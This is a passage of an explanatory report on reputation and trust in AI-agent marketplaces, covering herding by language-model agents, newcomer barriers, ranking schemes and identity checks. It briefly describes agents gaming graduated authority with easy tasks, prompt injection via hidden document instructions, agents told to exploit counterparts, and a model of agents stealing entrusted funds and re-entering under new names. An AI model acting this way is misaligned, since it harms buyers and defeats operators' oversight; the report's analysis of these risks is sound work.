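If the agents differ in quality, the plain urn favours the better one, but when the difference is small this happens too slowly to matter in practice. Suppose only successful jobs add a ball, and E succeeds 90% of the time and F 95%. F will eventually get almost all the work, but the ratio of E's balls to F's halves only when F's number of balls has grown by a factor of about 2^19, or 524,000. If E succeeded only 45% of the time and F 90%, a fourfold growth would be enough.

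Scores that use an average don't reward volume in this way, but they can still lock in an early leader if buyers always hire the top scorer. Under the Beta score, an agent without reviews stays at 0.5. Suppose E gets the first job by luck and succeeds 90% of the time, while F would succeed 99% of the time. E keeps the work until its bad reviews outnumber its good ones, and there is an eight in nine chance that they never will. F's quality doesn't affect that chance, because nobody observes it.

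### Music Lab, with people and with language models

Researchers can run the same market several times to tell whether a winner was good or just lucky. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with people in Music Lab, an online experiment published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Eight groups saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song, and a ninth group saw no counts. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the groups that saw counts, especially when the site listed songs in order of popularity.

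In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 168,480 agents built on 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that none would be in any model's training data, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

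For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing the counts, to measure each song's independent appeal. In eight other worlds of 720 agents, the agents saw the songs in random order with the counts beside the titles. In a further eight worlds, they saw the counts with the songs sorted from most to least recommended.

Hashemi and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each world departed from independent judgement. The measure multiplies each song's share of recommendations in the world with counts by the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the independent one, then adds up the results. If agents on their own would split evenly between two songs, a 60:40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and a 90:10 split gives 0.37. On average, the language models diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab when they saw only counts, and about four times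 as far when the list was also sorted by popularity. These multiples overstate the difference in how far market shares shifted, since divergence grows much faster than the shift.

The choices of the first 30 agents in each world predicted the songs' later success very well. The table shows how strongly that success correlated with those choices and with the songs' independent appeal.

| Population | Counts only: first 30 | Counts only: appeal | Ranked list: first 30 | Ranked list: appeal |
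|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

Copies of one model have similar preferences and would often agree anyway, so a high correlation with the first 30 agents doesn't by itself prove herding. The gap between the two correlations is better evidence. With ranked lists, the gap was 0.19 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.60 for the others. With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the later agents almost exactly reproduced whatever ranking the first 30 happened to create.

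People also corrected some of their early mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's sequence of choices in half and checked whether the later half came closer to the songs' independent ranking. It did in 15 of the 16 worlds with people, and with ranked lists their average correlation rose from 0.575 to 0.660. The language models' changes went in both directions and averaged about zero with ranked lists. A longer run might still have produced a correction, though judging by the urn model, it could have to be very long.

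Stronger models herded less. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ranked lists. With ranked lists, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, was −0.85 with ranked lists and −0.55 with counts alone. Success still became more concentrated in fewer songs with the stronger models. The Gini coefficient of the songs' shares rose from 0.53 without counts to 0.72 with ranked lists for reasoning models, and from 0.40 to 0.84 for non-reasoning models. A lower tendency to herd also did not bring reliable self-correction.

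The comparison with people is only rough, because people heard the music, decided how many songs to try and, in the version without ranking, saw a grid instead of a list. The comparison between models is more reliable, since all 13 did the same task. For reputation scores, a more important limit is that the counts included only praise. Other agents couldn't see when an agent read a song's lyrics and decided against it, so a weak early leader never lost points. A marketplace that also shows bad reviews gives later buyers a reason to abandon a leader that disappoints.

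### A freight market where the favourite fills up

A haulage firm can carry only a limited number of loads, whereas any number of agents can recommend the same song. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which 50 language-model agents each had one load to send each day for 30 days and chose among 20 carriers. Each agent saw the carriers' prices, ratings, numbers of rated shipments, sizes and specialties, and ranked its top three. The load went to the highest-ranked of the three that still had room. A carrier's rating was the share of its reviews that were positive, and some carriers began with long records and others with none.

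Demand was concentrated on a few carriers on the first day, before any agent could have followed another. In one simulated market, agents using an OpenAI model sent up to 38 of their 50 requests (76%) to the same carrier. Agents using Anthropic and Google models also chose that carrier more often than any other. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, so the models had evaluated the same list in the same way. Across five markets, the three most popular carriers received an average of 79% of first choices on the first day.

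The largest carrier could carry 70 tons a day, and the 50 loads totalled 800 tons on average, so even a carrier that every agent chose first could take only about 9% of the freight. Rejected loads went to the agents' second and third choices. Carriers that turned work away also raised their prices each day by 10% of their excess demand. In the market with the extreme favourite, the favourite's price reached the cap by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

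The overflow gave work to carriers with short records or none. One had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25 from four early reviews. It served 81 loads during the month and ended with a rating of 0.84. When Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price response to a fifth of its normal speed, carriers that had started without ratings still served 160 loads, compared with 196 at normal speed. The favourite lost its share more slowly but ended with a similar one. The capacity limit thus caused most of the spread of loads to other carriers, and prices affected how quickly it happened.

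Shippers paid for this correction, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and their average gain from a load halved. The correction was also incomplete, since after a month the three leading carriers still drew 42% of first choices (with recent days weighted more heavily), compared with 18% when shippers chose at random. When a rule much like Pólya's urn picked carriers in proportion to one plus their past matches, concentration stayed near the random level throughout. The language models' concentration therefore came mostly from their shared preferences, and less from accumulated success.

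Longer lists of candidates increased concentration for two of the three models. Each agent normally saw all 20 carriers. With the OpenAI model, the top three carriers' share stayed between 26% and 31% when the platform showed a random selection of three, five or ten, then rose to 40% with 15 and 43% with all 20. The share reached 51% for the Google model with all 20 carriers, but stayed between 25% and 31% for the Anthropic model at every length. Part of the increase is arithmetic, since a favourite that appears on only three lists in twenty can't get most of the requests. The shippers' gains fell as the lists grew longer, because more shippers bid up the price of the same few carriers.

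Several plausible remedies made little difference. The platform already shuffled the order of carriers for every request, and fixing the order did not clearly change concentration. Splitting the shippers among the three companies' models lowered the top three's share from 46% to 41%, but this could be chance with so few runs, and the models tended to prefer the same carrier. Replacing customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability had no clear effect either, though that result is limited because a carrier's reliability in this market affected only its reviews, never whether a load arrived.

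Showing how much room each carrier had left worked much better. The top three carriers' share fell from 46% to 29%, and the shippers' average gain rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Agents avoided full carriers from the start, so fewer loads failed and prices rose less. The total gain of both sides rose from 0.63 to 0.76 because loads that would otherwise have failed reached a carrier with room, so the shippers' gain did not come only at the carriers' expense.

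### Diagon: agents trading real tasks

The agents in the song and freight experiments only made choices, but *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) built a market in which 25 agents also did the work. The agents used five different models, and each had one of five specialities, such as data science or coding. In each round, every agent received two tasks from its owner and had to hire another agent to do them. Other agents submitted sealed bids, and the hiring agent chose a contractor based on price, proposal and reputation. After inspecting the result, it paid between half and all of the agreed price. An agent's reputation for hiring was the average fraction of the agreed price that it had paid, and its reputation as a contractor was the average fraction that it had received.

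Liu and colleagues compared this market with one in which every agent did its own tasks. With trade, work was distributed less evenly (the Gini coefficient of contracts was 0.394, against 0.281 without trade), but wealth was distributed more evenly (0.331 against 0.423). Agents also ended up richer on average, with $166 against $50.50. One reason may be that every agent had an income that didn't depend on winning contracts. Its owner sent it two tasks a round, and it kept the difference between the reward for a task and what it paid the contractor. An agent on a real marketplace that only sells its services has no such income, so concentrated work would mean concentrated earnings.

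The market itself helped the leaders by replacing the poorest agent every six rounds with a copy of the richest, with the same model and skills. The copy received the removed agent's remaining money but no reputation, and the scoring rule gave it an average of zero until it traded. The version without trade used the same copying, so copying can't explain the difference between the Gini coefficients. But it does mean that a successful type of agent could multiply whether or not buyers favoured it.

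Liu and colleagues then changed the rules or the agents' instructions one at a time. The table gives the share of jobs that ended in a dispute, meaning the contractor got less than 95% of the agreed price.

| Change | Jobs in dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1% |
| Agents told to collaborate | 39.1% |
| Agents told to be honest | 41.6% |
| Agents told to exploit others | 43.2% |
| Agents can see each other's model | 44.2% |
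| Three times the selection pressure | 45.6% |
| All agents on one model family | 46.0% |

Two of the changes affected who traded with whom, although disputes are not a measure of concentration. Agents that could see which model others used largely stopped trading with agents from other model families, which was the largest effect in the study. Stronger selection, which copied rich agents and removed poor ones more aggressively, worsened most of the outcomes that Liu and colleagues measured.

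In Diagon, the agents' balances had drifted apart by round 6, and the five richest agents at round 24 were still the five richest at round 48. This could be cumulative advantage, or those agents could have had cheaper models and more useful skills. Telling the two apart would require parallel worlds, as in Music Lab, with the same agents and different early luck. An agent's wealth was only moderately correlated with its reputation as a contractor (0.36), and somewhat more with its reputation for paying others (0.44). Versions of the paper differ on whether trade became more concentrated over time. In one, the Gini coefficient of trade volume rises from about 0.30 to 0.40 over 24 rounds, and in another it stays between 0.34 and 0.37.

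### Whether software agents are more like songs or lorries

The most obvious difference between the song and freight experiments is capacity, since a song could collect every recommendation in its world but no carrier could take a tenth of the freight. The information agents had also mattered. The song agents chose which lyrics to read with little besides titles and counts to go on, and the counts strongly influenced them. Ezaki and colleagues also tested a popularity score based on recent transactions, but it had no clear effect on shippers that already saw prices, ratings and specialties. Popularity probably influences buyers most when they know little else.

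Software agents are closer to songs than to freight carriers in how much demand they can serve. An owner can run many copies of an agent at once, at roughly the same computing cost per job. If the copies share a single persistent identity, as on OKX AI, all their jobs add to one record. Agents could also hold several jobs at once in the gig market of Chiu and colleagues, where a single kind of skill led to high concentration. A popular agent that can be copied cheaply has no reason to turn buyers away, so unrated agents would not get the overflow work that gave unrated carriers their trials in the freight market.

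Some agents do have limited capacity. An agent that needs a human expert to approve each result, or exclusive access to a piece of equipment, can fill up like a lorry, and an owner may run short of money for computing. A lorry's capacity holds back whichever carrier is most popular, but the caps that marketplaces set on job size work differently. On AbbaBaba, a higher score raises the value of the jobs an agent may take, so the cap restricts newcomers most and loosens for the leader.

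Higher prices could still slow a leader down. The carriers in the freight market automatically raised their prices when they turned loads away. An owner may also charge more as its agent's reputation grows, and buyers who care about price will then try cheaper rivals. But an owner whose costs don't rise with demand can instead keep the price low and take the whole market.

Differences in what buyers need also slow the growth of early leads, even without scarcity. In the freight market, shippers told to put cost first spread their business across the cheap carriers, while those told to put reliability first paid nearly three times as much for carriers with better records. The variety of skills in Chiu and colleagues' gig market had a similar effect.

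An operator could also deliberately create scarcity by limiting how many jobs an agent may hold at a time. The freight study understates how much this would hurt buyers. Its shippers lost nothing by using a less reliable carrier, because every load that found a carrier arrived. Buyers of software audits or legal research, however, would get worse work whenever the limit sent them to a worse agent, and would have to weigh that loss against the chance of discovering a better agent.

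## What newcomers pay

A new software agent can't count on the kind of overflow work that unrated carriers got in the freight market, so it has to find a buyer willing to choose it over agents with good records. Buyers have reason to hesitate, because the new agent may be bad at the job or may be an old agent that cheated its customers and came back under another name.

### Why buyers distrust every stranger

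*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the second problem with a game between randomly paired players. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. Cheating always raises a player's own score by 1 point and lowers the opponent's by 2. Everyone can see the history of every identity, and after each round some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

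If players keep one identity for life, they can sustain honesty by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the last round and cooperating with everyone else, including newcomers. A player who cheats gains 1 point in that round but loses 2 in the next. If new identities are free, this punishment no longer works, because the cheat can take a new name and everyone will cooperate with it. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever after a single case of cheating, but then one typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

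Friedman and Resnick's alternative is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, and newcomers have to cooperate with them anyway. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, so that the average stay is 10 rounds. Friedman and Resnick's formula then requires veterans to cheat newcomers 58.5% of the time. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 point. In the next round, if it is still in the game, it returns as a newcomer. It then risks losing 2 points to a veteran, or missing the extra point that a veteran can take from a newcomer. Its expected loss is

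0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.0

which exactly cancels the gain.

The same dues apply to an honest newcomer. Its expected score in the first round is −0.05, when full cooperation would have given it 1. Later, as a veteran, it wins back about 0.53 points on average by cheating newcomers itself. Its net loss is 0.53 of the 10 points it could have earned, because each time a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains only 1. The net loss stays near half a point however long players stay, so it is 11% of the possible score if the average stay is 5 rounds and 1% if it is 50. A player who leaves after one round wins nothing back.

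Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes, no convention does noticeably better than a transfer from newcomers to veterans. Players have a reason to protect a good name only if veterans do better than newcomers, and the transfer creates that gap with the least waste. Sparing newcomers whenever nobody cheated in the previous round would rarely help them, because among 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about four rounds in 100,000 pass without one.

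By the same reasoning, a slow start, in which newcomers play only for low stakes, is more wasteful than dues because veterans gain nothing from it. AbbaBaba's rule that an agent must score 10 before it can leave the test network is a slow start. The rule may still be worthwhile because a trial period also shows whether an agent is competent, a benefit missing from Friedman and Resnick's game, where players don't differ in skill.

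### Entry fees and single identities

A market can also charge money for a new name. Like dues, an entry fee deters cheats, who must pay it again each time they return, but no value is lost because somebody receives the money.

Entry fees are hard to set because owners differ in wealth. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, and a tenth of players leave each round. A rich cheat gains 1 point and expects to lose 0.9 × 0.01 × the fee when it buys its next name, so the fee must be at least 111 to stop it. A poor player can expect only 10 points in total and would never join at that price. A fee just under 10 would let poor players in, but would reduce a rich cheat's expected score by less than a tenth of a point. On an agent marketplace, a registration fee could be too high for a student with one agent, yet low enough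 for a large company to pay thousands of times. Sharing the fees among current players doesn't fully solve this, since people who leave early never recover what they paid. A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest players, but it needs an authority that decides when to keep the money.

Friedman and Resnick preferred giving each person a single identity per market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies one identifier. A technique called a blind signature lets it do this without learning which identifier it has certified, so a person's record in the market stays separate from their legal name. Players then cooperate with holders of certified identifiers and cheat everyone else. Honest newcomers get good treatment from their first round, whatever their wealth.

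This remedy excludes people who can't prove their identity to the intermediary, or who don't trust it enough to try. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, since an owner can create any number of agents. One agent's record of cheating would then carry over to the owner's next agent.

### The first job

Newcomers have trouble getting hired even when everyone believes they are honest, because somebody has to find out whether they are good at the work. The evidence for this comes from people and firms, not AI agents.

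In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2013; journal version 2014), Pallais ran an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers. She advertised data-entry jobs of up to 10 hours, and 3,767 workers applied asking for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random, rated their work and posted the ratings publicly. Among workers who had never had a job on oDesk, 12% of those she didn't hire found work there in the next two months, and the group's average earnings were $10, counting those who earned nothing. Of those she hired and rated with a short, uninformative comment, 30% found further work, and average earnings were $27. The same treatment made no significant difference for workers who had already had a job on oDesk.

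The rating seems to have mattered more than the hiring. For nine to 11 days, other employers could see that Pallais had hired these workers but not how she had rated them. During the week of the job, the workers were no more likely than the others to find additional work. They got more jobs as soon as the ratings appeared.

Hiring a worker cost Pallais $16.64 on average. Over six months, the workers she hired earned about $66 more each than the others, so the trials look like a good investment. Individual employers still have little reason to run them. Suppose a trial costs an employer $5 more than the newcomer's work is worth, one newcomer in four proves to be good, and a good one is worth $40 more to later employers than whoever they would otherwise have hired. The average trial then creates $10 of value for $5. But the rating is public, so other employers bid up a good newcomer's pay,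 and the employer who ran the trial gets nothing for its $5. The newcomer would gladly cover that cost, but oDesk didn't allow wages below zero.

Pallais also estimated the effect on the whole market by comparing job categories that received many of her workers with categories that received few. The workers she hired put in about 1,010 extra hours a week, and total hours rose by about 950, so they took little work from others. But hourly wages fell by about 22 cents, so the new competition lowered established workers' hourly pay. These market-wide estimates are less certain than her main result because she did not assign the categories at random.

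Newcomers can make up for their lack of reputation by offering buyers a discount. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that few do. The novice freelancers surveyed thought that employers would take a low wage as a sign of poor work, and were unsure of their own ability. Discounts can also mislead later buyers. *Harvesting Ratings* models competition between an established firm and a newcomer, and assumes that customers rate value for money. In the model, bad newcomers can get good ratings by charging low prices, which makes good ratings less informative and discourages good newcomers from entering.

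Agent markets could avoid some of this. An agent's owner could promise a full refund through an escrow contract, which oDesk's workers had no practical way to do. The buyer would still lose time if the agent failed, and someone would have to judge the work.

*Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) models how slow recognition affects firms deciding whether to enter a market. Prices are fixed, each firm can serve a limited number of customers, and nobody, including the firm itself, knows a new firm's quality. The best-rated firms sell out and collect the most reviews, while newcomers, which need reviews, get few. The best-rated firms have the least use for reviews, because more praise can't bring them more customers and criticism can make them lose their position.

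Suppose a firm at the top earns 100 a year, and that discounting and the risk of closure together reduce the value of future income at a continuous rate of 20% a year. A secure place at the top is then worth 500. A newcomer with an even chance of getting there can expect about 205 if it takes one year and 137 if it takes three. If entry costs 170, firms enter in the first case but not the second.

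Vellodi's solution resembles academic tenure. Once a firm's rating reaches a certain level, the platform stops adding reviews, so the firm keeps its rating and sells out for as long as it survives. Some bad firms get tenure by luck, but customers still gain overall because the prospect of tenure attracts more firms and fewer customers get turned away. If firms can set their own prices, though, this advantage disappears and the platform does best to publish every review. Developers on OKX AI set their own prices, and most software agents can serve far more buyers than the firms in the model, so tenure there would probably protect the leaders without helping customers much.

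### A guaranteed rank and borrowed standing

Two recent scoring systems try to give newcomers a starting position. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC for marketplaces of AI agents. Like EigenTrust, it passes scores along a network, but it calculates two of them. Usage, *x*, depends on how often other agents call an agent, and competence, *y*, on how well those calls turned out:

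*x* = *α* × (usage passed on through calls) + (1 − *α*) × *v*

*y* = *β* × (competence passed on through results) + (1 − *β*) × *w*

An agent's rank is *x*^*p* × *y*^(1 − *p*), divided by the total for all agents, where *x* is its usage, *y* is its competence, and *p* sets the balance between them. The operator chooses *v* and *w* in advance, and each agent gets a share of both. An agent's usage never falls below (1 − *α*) times its share of *v*, because the rest of its usage score can't be negative. Its competence has a similar floor, so every agent has a positive rank, even if nobody has ever called it. EigenTrust gives such preset shares only to a few pre-trusted peers.

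Whether a newcomer gets any work depends on how buyers select agents. In a market of 100 agents with equal shares, a newcomer's rank is at least 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015 if *α* and *β* are 0.85, a common choice in rankings of this type. The average rank is 0.01. If buyers make 200 calls per round, as in one of the paper's simulations, and choose agents in proportion to rank, a newcomer at the minimum rank can expect a call about every three rounds. With 10,000 agents and the same number of calls, the expected wait is more than 300 rounds. If buyers always choose the top-ranked agent, the newcomer never gets a call.

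Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest a different selection rule, which adds an agent's popularity, the buyer's own noisy estimate of its competence, its rank and a small constant. Competence runs from 0 to 1, while ranks among 100 agents average 0.01, so rank adds very little to the sum unless the operator rescales it. In their simulation, a highly competent newcomer joined in round 18 and its rank rose gradually, or faster if the operator gave newcomers a larger share of *v* and *w*. This is weak evidence that the floor works, because the test tracked the newcomer's rank, not the calls it received. The buyers' estimates may also have reflected the newcomer's competence before it had any record, an advantage a real newcomer wouldn't have.

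Ranks always add up to 1, so the floor lowers the ranks of agents with records. Operators can also give larger shares to verified agents. If 20 of the 100 agents are verified and share half of *v*, each has four times the usage floor of an unverified agent. New identities also start with little influence, which grows over several rounds unless the owner deposits a stake or provides other proof of identity. Owners without money or credentials therefore have to wait for their agents to gain influence.

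RepuLink, which Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, designed for distributed networks in general, lends newcomers the reputation of participants who vouch for them:

starting score = (1 − *m*) × sum over endorsers of (newcomer's share of the endorser's backing × endorser's reputation)

Here *m* is the weight that the system gives to past dealings, as opposed to endorsements. If *m* is 0.5, an endorser with a reputation of 0.02 that backs four agents equally gives a newcomer among them 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0025. An endorser with a tenth of that reputation gives a tenth as much. A newcomer without endorsers starts at zero, so a buyer who chooses in proportion to score would never hire it.

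Wu and Konstantinidis gave three simulated newcomers 50 endorsers each, drawn mainly from high-reputation participants for the first newcomer, average for the second and low for the third. Their starting scores were high, medium and low, respectively. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but it doesn't show that newcomers with better endorsers do better work.

Wu and Konstantinidis also tested RepuLink on data from two Bitcoin trading sites. Given a random pair of users, one with a high reputation and one with a low one, RepuLink ranked the high-reputation user first 81% of the time on one site and 85% on the other, compared with 73% and 77% for the best rival systems. The trading data contained no endorsements, so they added links from Epinions, a consumer review site, and counted endorsements when they decided who had a high reputation. The test therefore partly favors systems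 that use endorsements, and it covers users with records, not newcomers.

RepuLink's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the first site and from 79% to 85% on the second as *m* increased from 0.1 to 0.9. But the same increase cuts the multiplier on a newcomer's borrowed standing from 0.9 to 0.1, so the setting that works best for established users helps newcomers least.

Endorsers in RepuLink also gain or lose reputation with the agents they back. In a small simulation, two participants who behaved equally well ended with scores of about 0.87 and 0.60 because one had endorsed a good participant and the other a bad one. This protects buyers by giving endorsers a reason to be careful, but careful endorsers will mostly back agents whose owners they already know. An excellent agent from an unknown developer may therefore get no endorsements.

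There is some evidence that vouching works among human workers. On oDesk, agencies run by established workers endorsed newcomers in return for a cut of their pay. Pallais, citing work by Stanton and Thomas, reports that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it, but lost the advantage once employers could see reviews of their own work.

### Who pays for trials, tests and inherited reputation

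An operator can reserve some jobs for newcomers, as EigenTrust does with 10% of downloads. Suppose a market handles 1,000 jobs worth $20 each, and established agents succeed 90% of the time and newcomers 60%. If 100 jobs go to newcomers, 30 more jobs fail, at a cost of $600. Without compensation, 30 buyers each lose $20. The operator could instead cover their losses with a levy of 60 cents on every job. It has a reason to organise this because it can earn commission on a good newcomer's later jobs, whoever the buyer is.

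For some software tasks, a buyer could make a trial cheaper by giving the same job to an established agent and a newcomer, risking only the newcomer's fee. This works for a code review but not for booking a flight. Jobs reserved for newcomers also attract cheats, who can get another trial under each new name, so these jobs probably need an entry fee or proof of the owner's identity.

Paid tests shift the cost to the newcomer's owner. Like entry fees, they are hardest on small owners because the price is fixed, but they also make a returning cheat pay again. oDesk offered about 300 skills tests, and the inexperienced workers in Pallais's study had passed 2.7 of them on average, yet few of those she didn't hire found a job. One reason may be that tests don't show whether someone is reliable. When Pallais's more detailed comments revealed that a worker had missed the deadline, the worker's later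 earnings fell by $35 on average, while comments on speed and accuracy had no clear effect. However, deadlines came first in the comment, and employers often had to click to see the rest. Tests of AI agents have a further weakness, because an owner can switch to a cheaper model after the agent passes.

A newcomer that inherits its developer's reputation, as on GateChain, gives up nothing in return, although the developer risks that reputation if the agent cheats. Rivals from unknown developers start further behind as a result. Buyers are also worse off if the developer's good record was for a different kind of work.

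An operator can make the advantage an agent inherits from its developer fade by treating it as a few imaginary reviews in a Bayesian average. Suppose agents from a well-known developer start with five imaginary reviews averaging 0.95, and agents from unknown developers start with five averaging 0.60. The gap between two equally good agents starts at 0.35 and falls to 0.07 once each has 20 real reviews. The agent from the unknown developer still has to get those 20 jobs, so this helps it little unless the operator also reserves some work for newcomers.

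## Permissions granted on reputation, and the temptation to cash it in

An agent with a good record can get jobs. Buyers and operators may also let it spend larger sums, see private data or work without anyone checking each step, which gives it more to steal.

### Graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues call this arrangement graduated authority. They propose value caps and mandatory oversight for agents with little trust, which loosen as an agent's reputation grows. They argue for it mainly on cost, since a buyer that trusts an agent can spend less on watching it and checking its results.

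The access an agent gains from a good reputation depends on the task. Standing permissions for routine work stay valid from job to job, and an agent can qualify for them through its score, membership of an organisation or a current safety certificate. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, no score is enough. The agent gets access just in time, only to what the task needs and only until the task ends, and a human may have to approve it first. One reason is the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent that holds valid credentials into misusing them, for instance through instructions hidden in a document. A long record of honest work does not protect against this.

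An agent that hires another for part of a job may pass on only the permissions that this part requires. If an agent's score drops suddenly, or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour, the system automatically cancels its access at once, all the way down the chain of agents it has hired.

This design is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could game it by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks to build up its score. Their paper and *AgentReputation* both favour separate records for different kinds of work, so that a good record in translation would not earn an agent any permissions in banking.

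### Either side of the line

Suppose a marketplace lets an agent take jobs of any size once its Beta score reaches 0.90, and caps every other agent at $100 a job. Agents J and L have each done 48 jobs. J has 44 good reviews, so its score is (44 + 1) ÷ (48 + 2) = 0.90. L has 43, so its score is 0.88. If buyers offer each of them ten $50 jobs and ten $500 jobs a month, J's one extra good review lets it earn $5,500 a month, while L can earn only $500.

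That review is weak evidence of which agent is better. Two agents that each have a 90% chance of succeeding at any job have about an even chance of landing on opposite sides of the line after 48 jobs. One more bad review would take J down to 0.88, and it would then need nine good reviews in a row, all from small jobs, to get back.

Tomašev and colleagues worry about a similar instability, in which a task bounces back and forth between agents that barely qualify. They suggest waiting periods before an agent can bid again, damping factors that slow changes in reputation, and fees for frequent reassignment. An operator could also use two thresholds, granting the larger permission at 0.90 and withdrawing it only below 0.86. J would then keep its permission until its third bad review in a row. But damping and double thresholds also delay action against an agent that has turned dishonest, so the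 operator needs a separate trigger for suspected fraud. A cap that rises smoothly with the score would remove the sudden jump in permissions altogether.

### What decides access in 2026

Payment companies and websites mostly admit agents because of who stands behind them, and much less because of how well the agents have behaved.

Know Your Agent checks, named after the Know Your Customer rules that make banks verify their clients, establish an agent's identity attributes, authorisations and permissions, according to Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026). Access therefore depends on verified identity. One company in the article, Billions, comes closer to a reputation system by giving each agent an identifier to which others can attach public statements. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*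 (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the industry body FIDO Alliance, sets out three requirements for agent payments. The agent must prove what it is and who deployed it, a person must set limits on what it may do, and that person must be able to withdraw its authority at any time. These requirements don't depend on a track record, so a new agent can meet them.

Visa vets AI agents against standards of trust and reliability before admitting them to its Intelligent Commerce programme, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains. Merchants can then recognise what Visa calls "Visa-approved" agents by their cryptographic signatures. Websites use filters to keep bots out, and these can block honest shopping agents by mistake. Digital Transactions reports that Visa is working with the companies that run the filters so that they recognise agents from its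 programme. Shops could end up letting approved agents browse and pay while their filters treat unknown ones as hostile.

Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* describes a similar requirement that agents be registered and verified before they make any transaction on the network. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) launched a service for payments by machines, including payments between agents, with more than 30 early supporters, among them OKX. By September, Mastercard, Visa and Ant International had begun work on a shared Know Your Agent framework, according to Digital Transactions. A single approval or refusal might eventually determine whether an agent can use several networks. Access to both card networks depends on verified identity and enrolment in a company's programme.

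Name registries also rely on verified identity, but no payment company controls access to them. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agent Name Service in June. It ties each agent to an internet domain name, so others can look up whom the agent represents, what permissions it has, and whether its code and operational history are unchanged. *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS* (It's FOSS) describes how certificates and a public log that nobody can edit support these claims.

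Some crypto marketplaces base an agent's access on its conduct. On AbbaBaba, for example, an agent's score determines how large a job it may take. Merely being listed in an open registry means much less. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most identities registered under ERC-8004 are placeholders with no working agent behind them.

AI companies that restrict access to their most dangerous models vet the organisation that applies, including what it wants the model for. An agent can't earn access by behaving well, and the organisation is responsible for whatever it builds.

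Identity checks let a newcomer with a known owner skip the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, and they give a cheated customer somebody to pursue. They don't show whether the agent does its work well. An agent with no verified owner may have nothing to lose but its reputation.

### When betrayal pays

Gatta and colleagues study when that loss is enough to keep an agent honest. In each period of their model, an agent handles a volume of business, *v*, that grows with its reputation. It can work honestly for a fee, or it can take part of what its customers have entrusted to it and start again with little or no reputation. A better reputation raises both the agent's future income from honest work and the amount it could take today.

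Betrayal brings in more than honest work in the current period if

[*θ* − *f* − *κS*(1 − *a*)] × *v* > *κR*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | Volume of business entrusted to the agent, at most 1 in the example below |
| *θ* | Share of that volume the agent can steal |
| *f* | Fee for honest work, as a share of the volume |
| *κS* | Stake the agent must deposit, as a share of the volume, which it loses if it betrays |
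| *a* | Cost of locking up each unit of stake for a period |
| *κR* | Fixed cost of getting back into business after a betrayal |

The condition comes from subtracting one payoff from the other. A betrayer takes *θv* but loses a stake of *κS* × *v* and a further *κR*. An honest agent earns *fv*, minus the cost of locking up its stake. Because honest agents bear that cost, the stake deters slightly less than its face value.

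Suppose an agent can steal 60% of its volume and earns a fee of 10%. It must stake 30%, locking up the stake costs 5% of its value, and coming back costs 0.1. Before the cost of coming back, the net gain from betrayal per unit of volume is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.215, so betrayal is immediately profitable when *v* exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.215, or about 0.47. Without a stake, the threshold would be 0.2. Smaller agents stay honest because their net gain wouldn't cover the cost of coming back. Removing the immediate gain for an agent with the largest possible volume requires a stake above (0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.95, or about 42%.

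Even that may not be enough, because the condition leaves out the cost of doing the work well, which an agent saves by betraying. If good work cost 0.05 a period, betrayal would be profitable at volumes of 0.23 and above with the 30% stake, and it would take a stake of about 47% to remove the largest agent's immediate gain.

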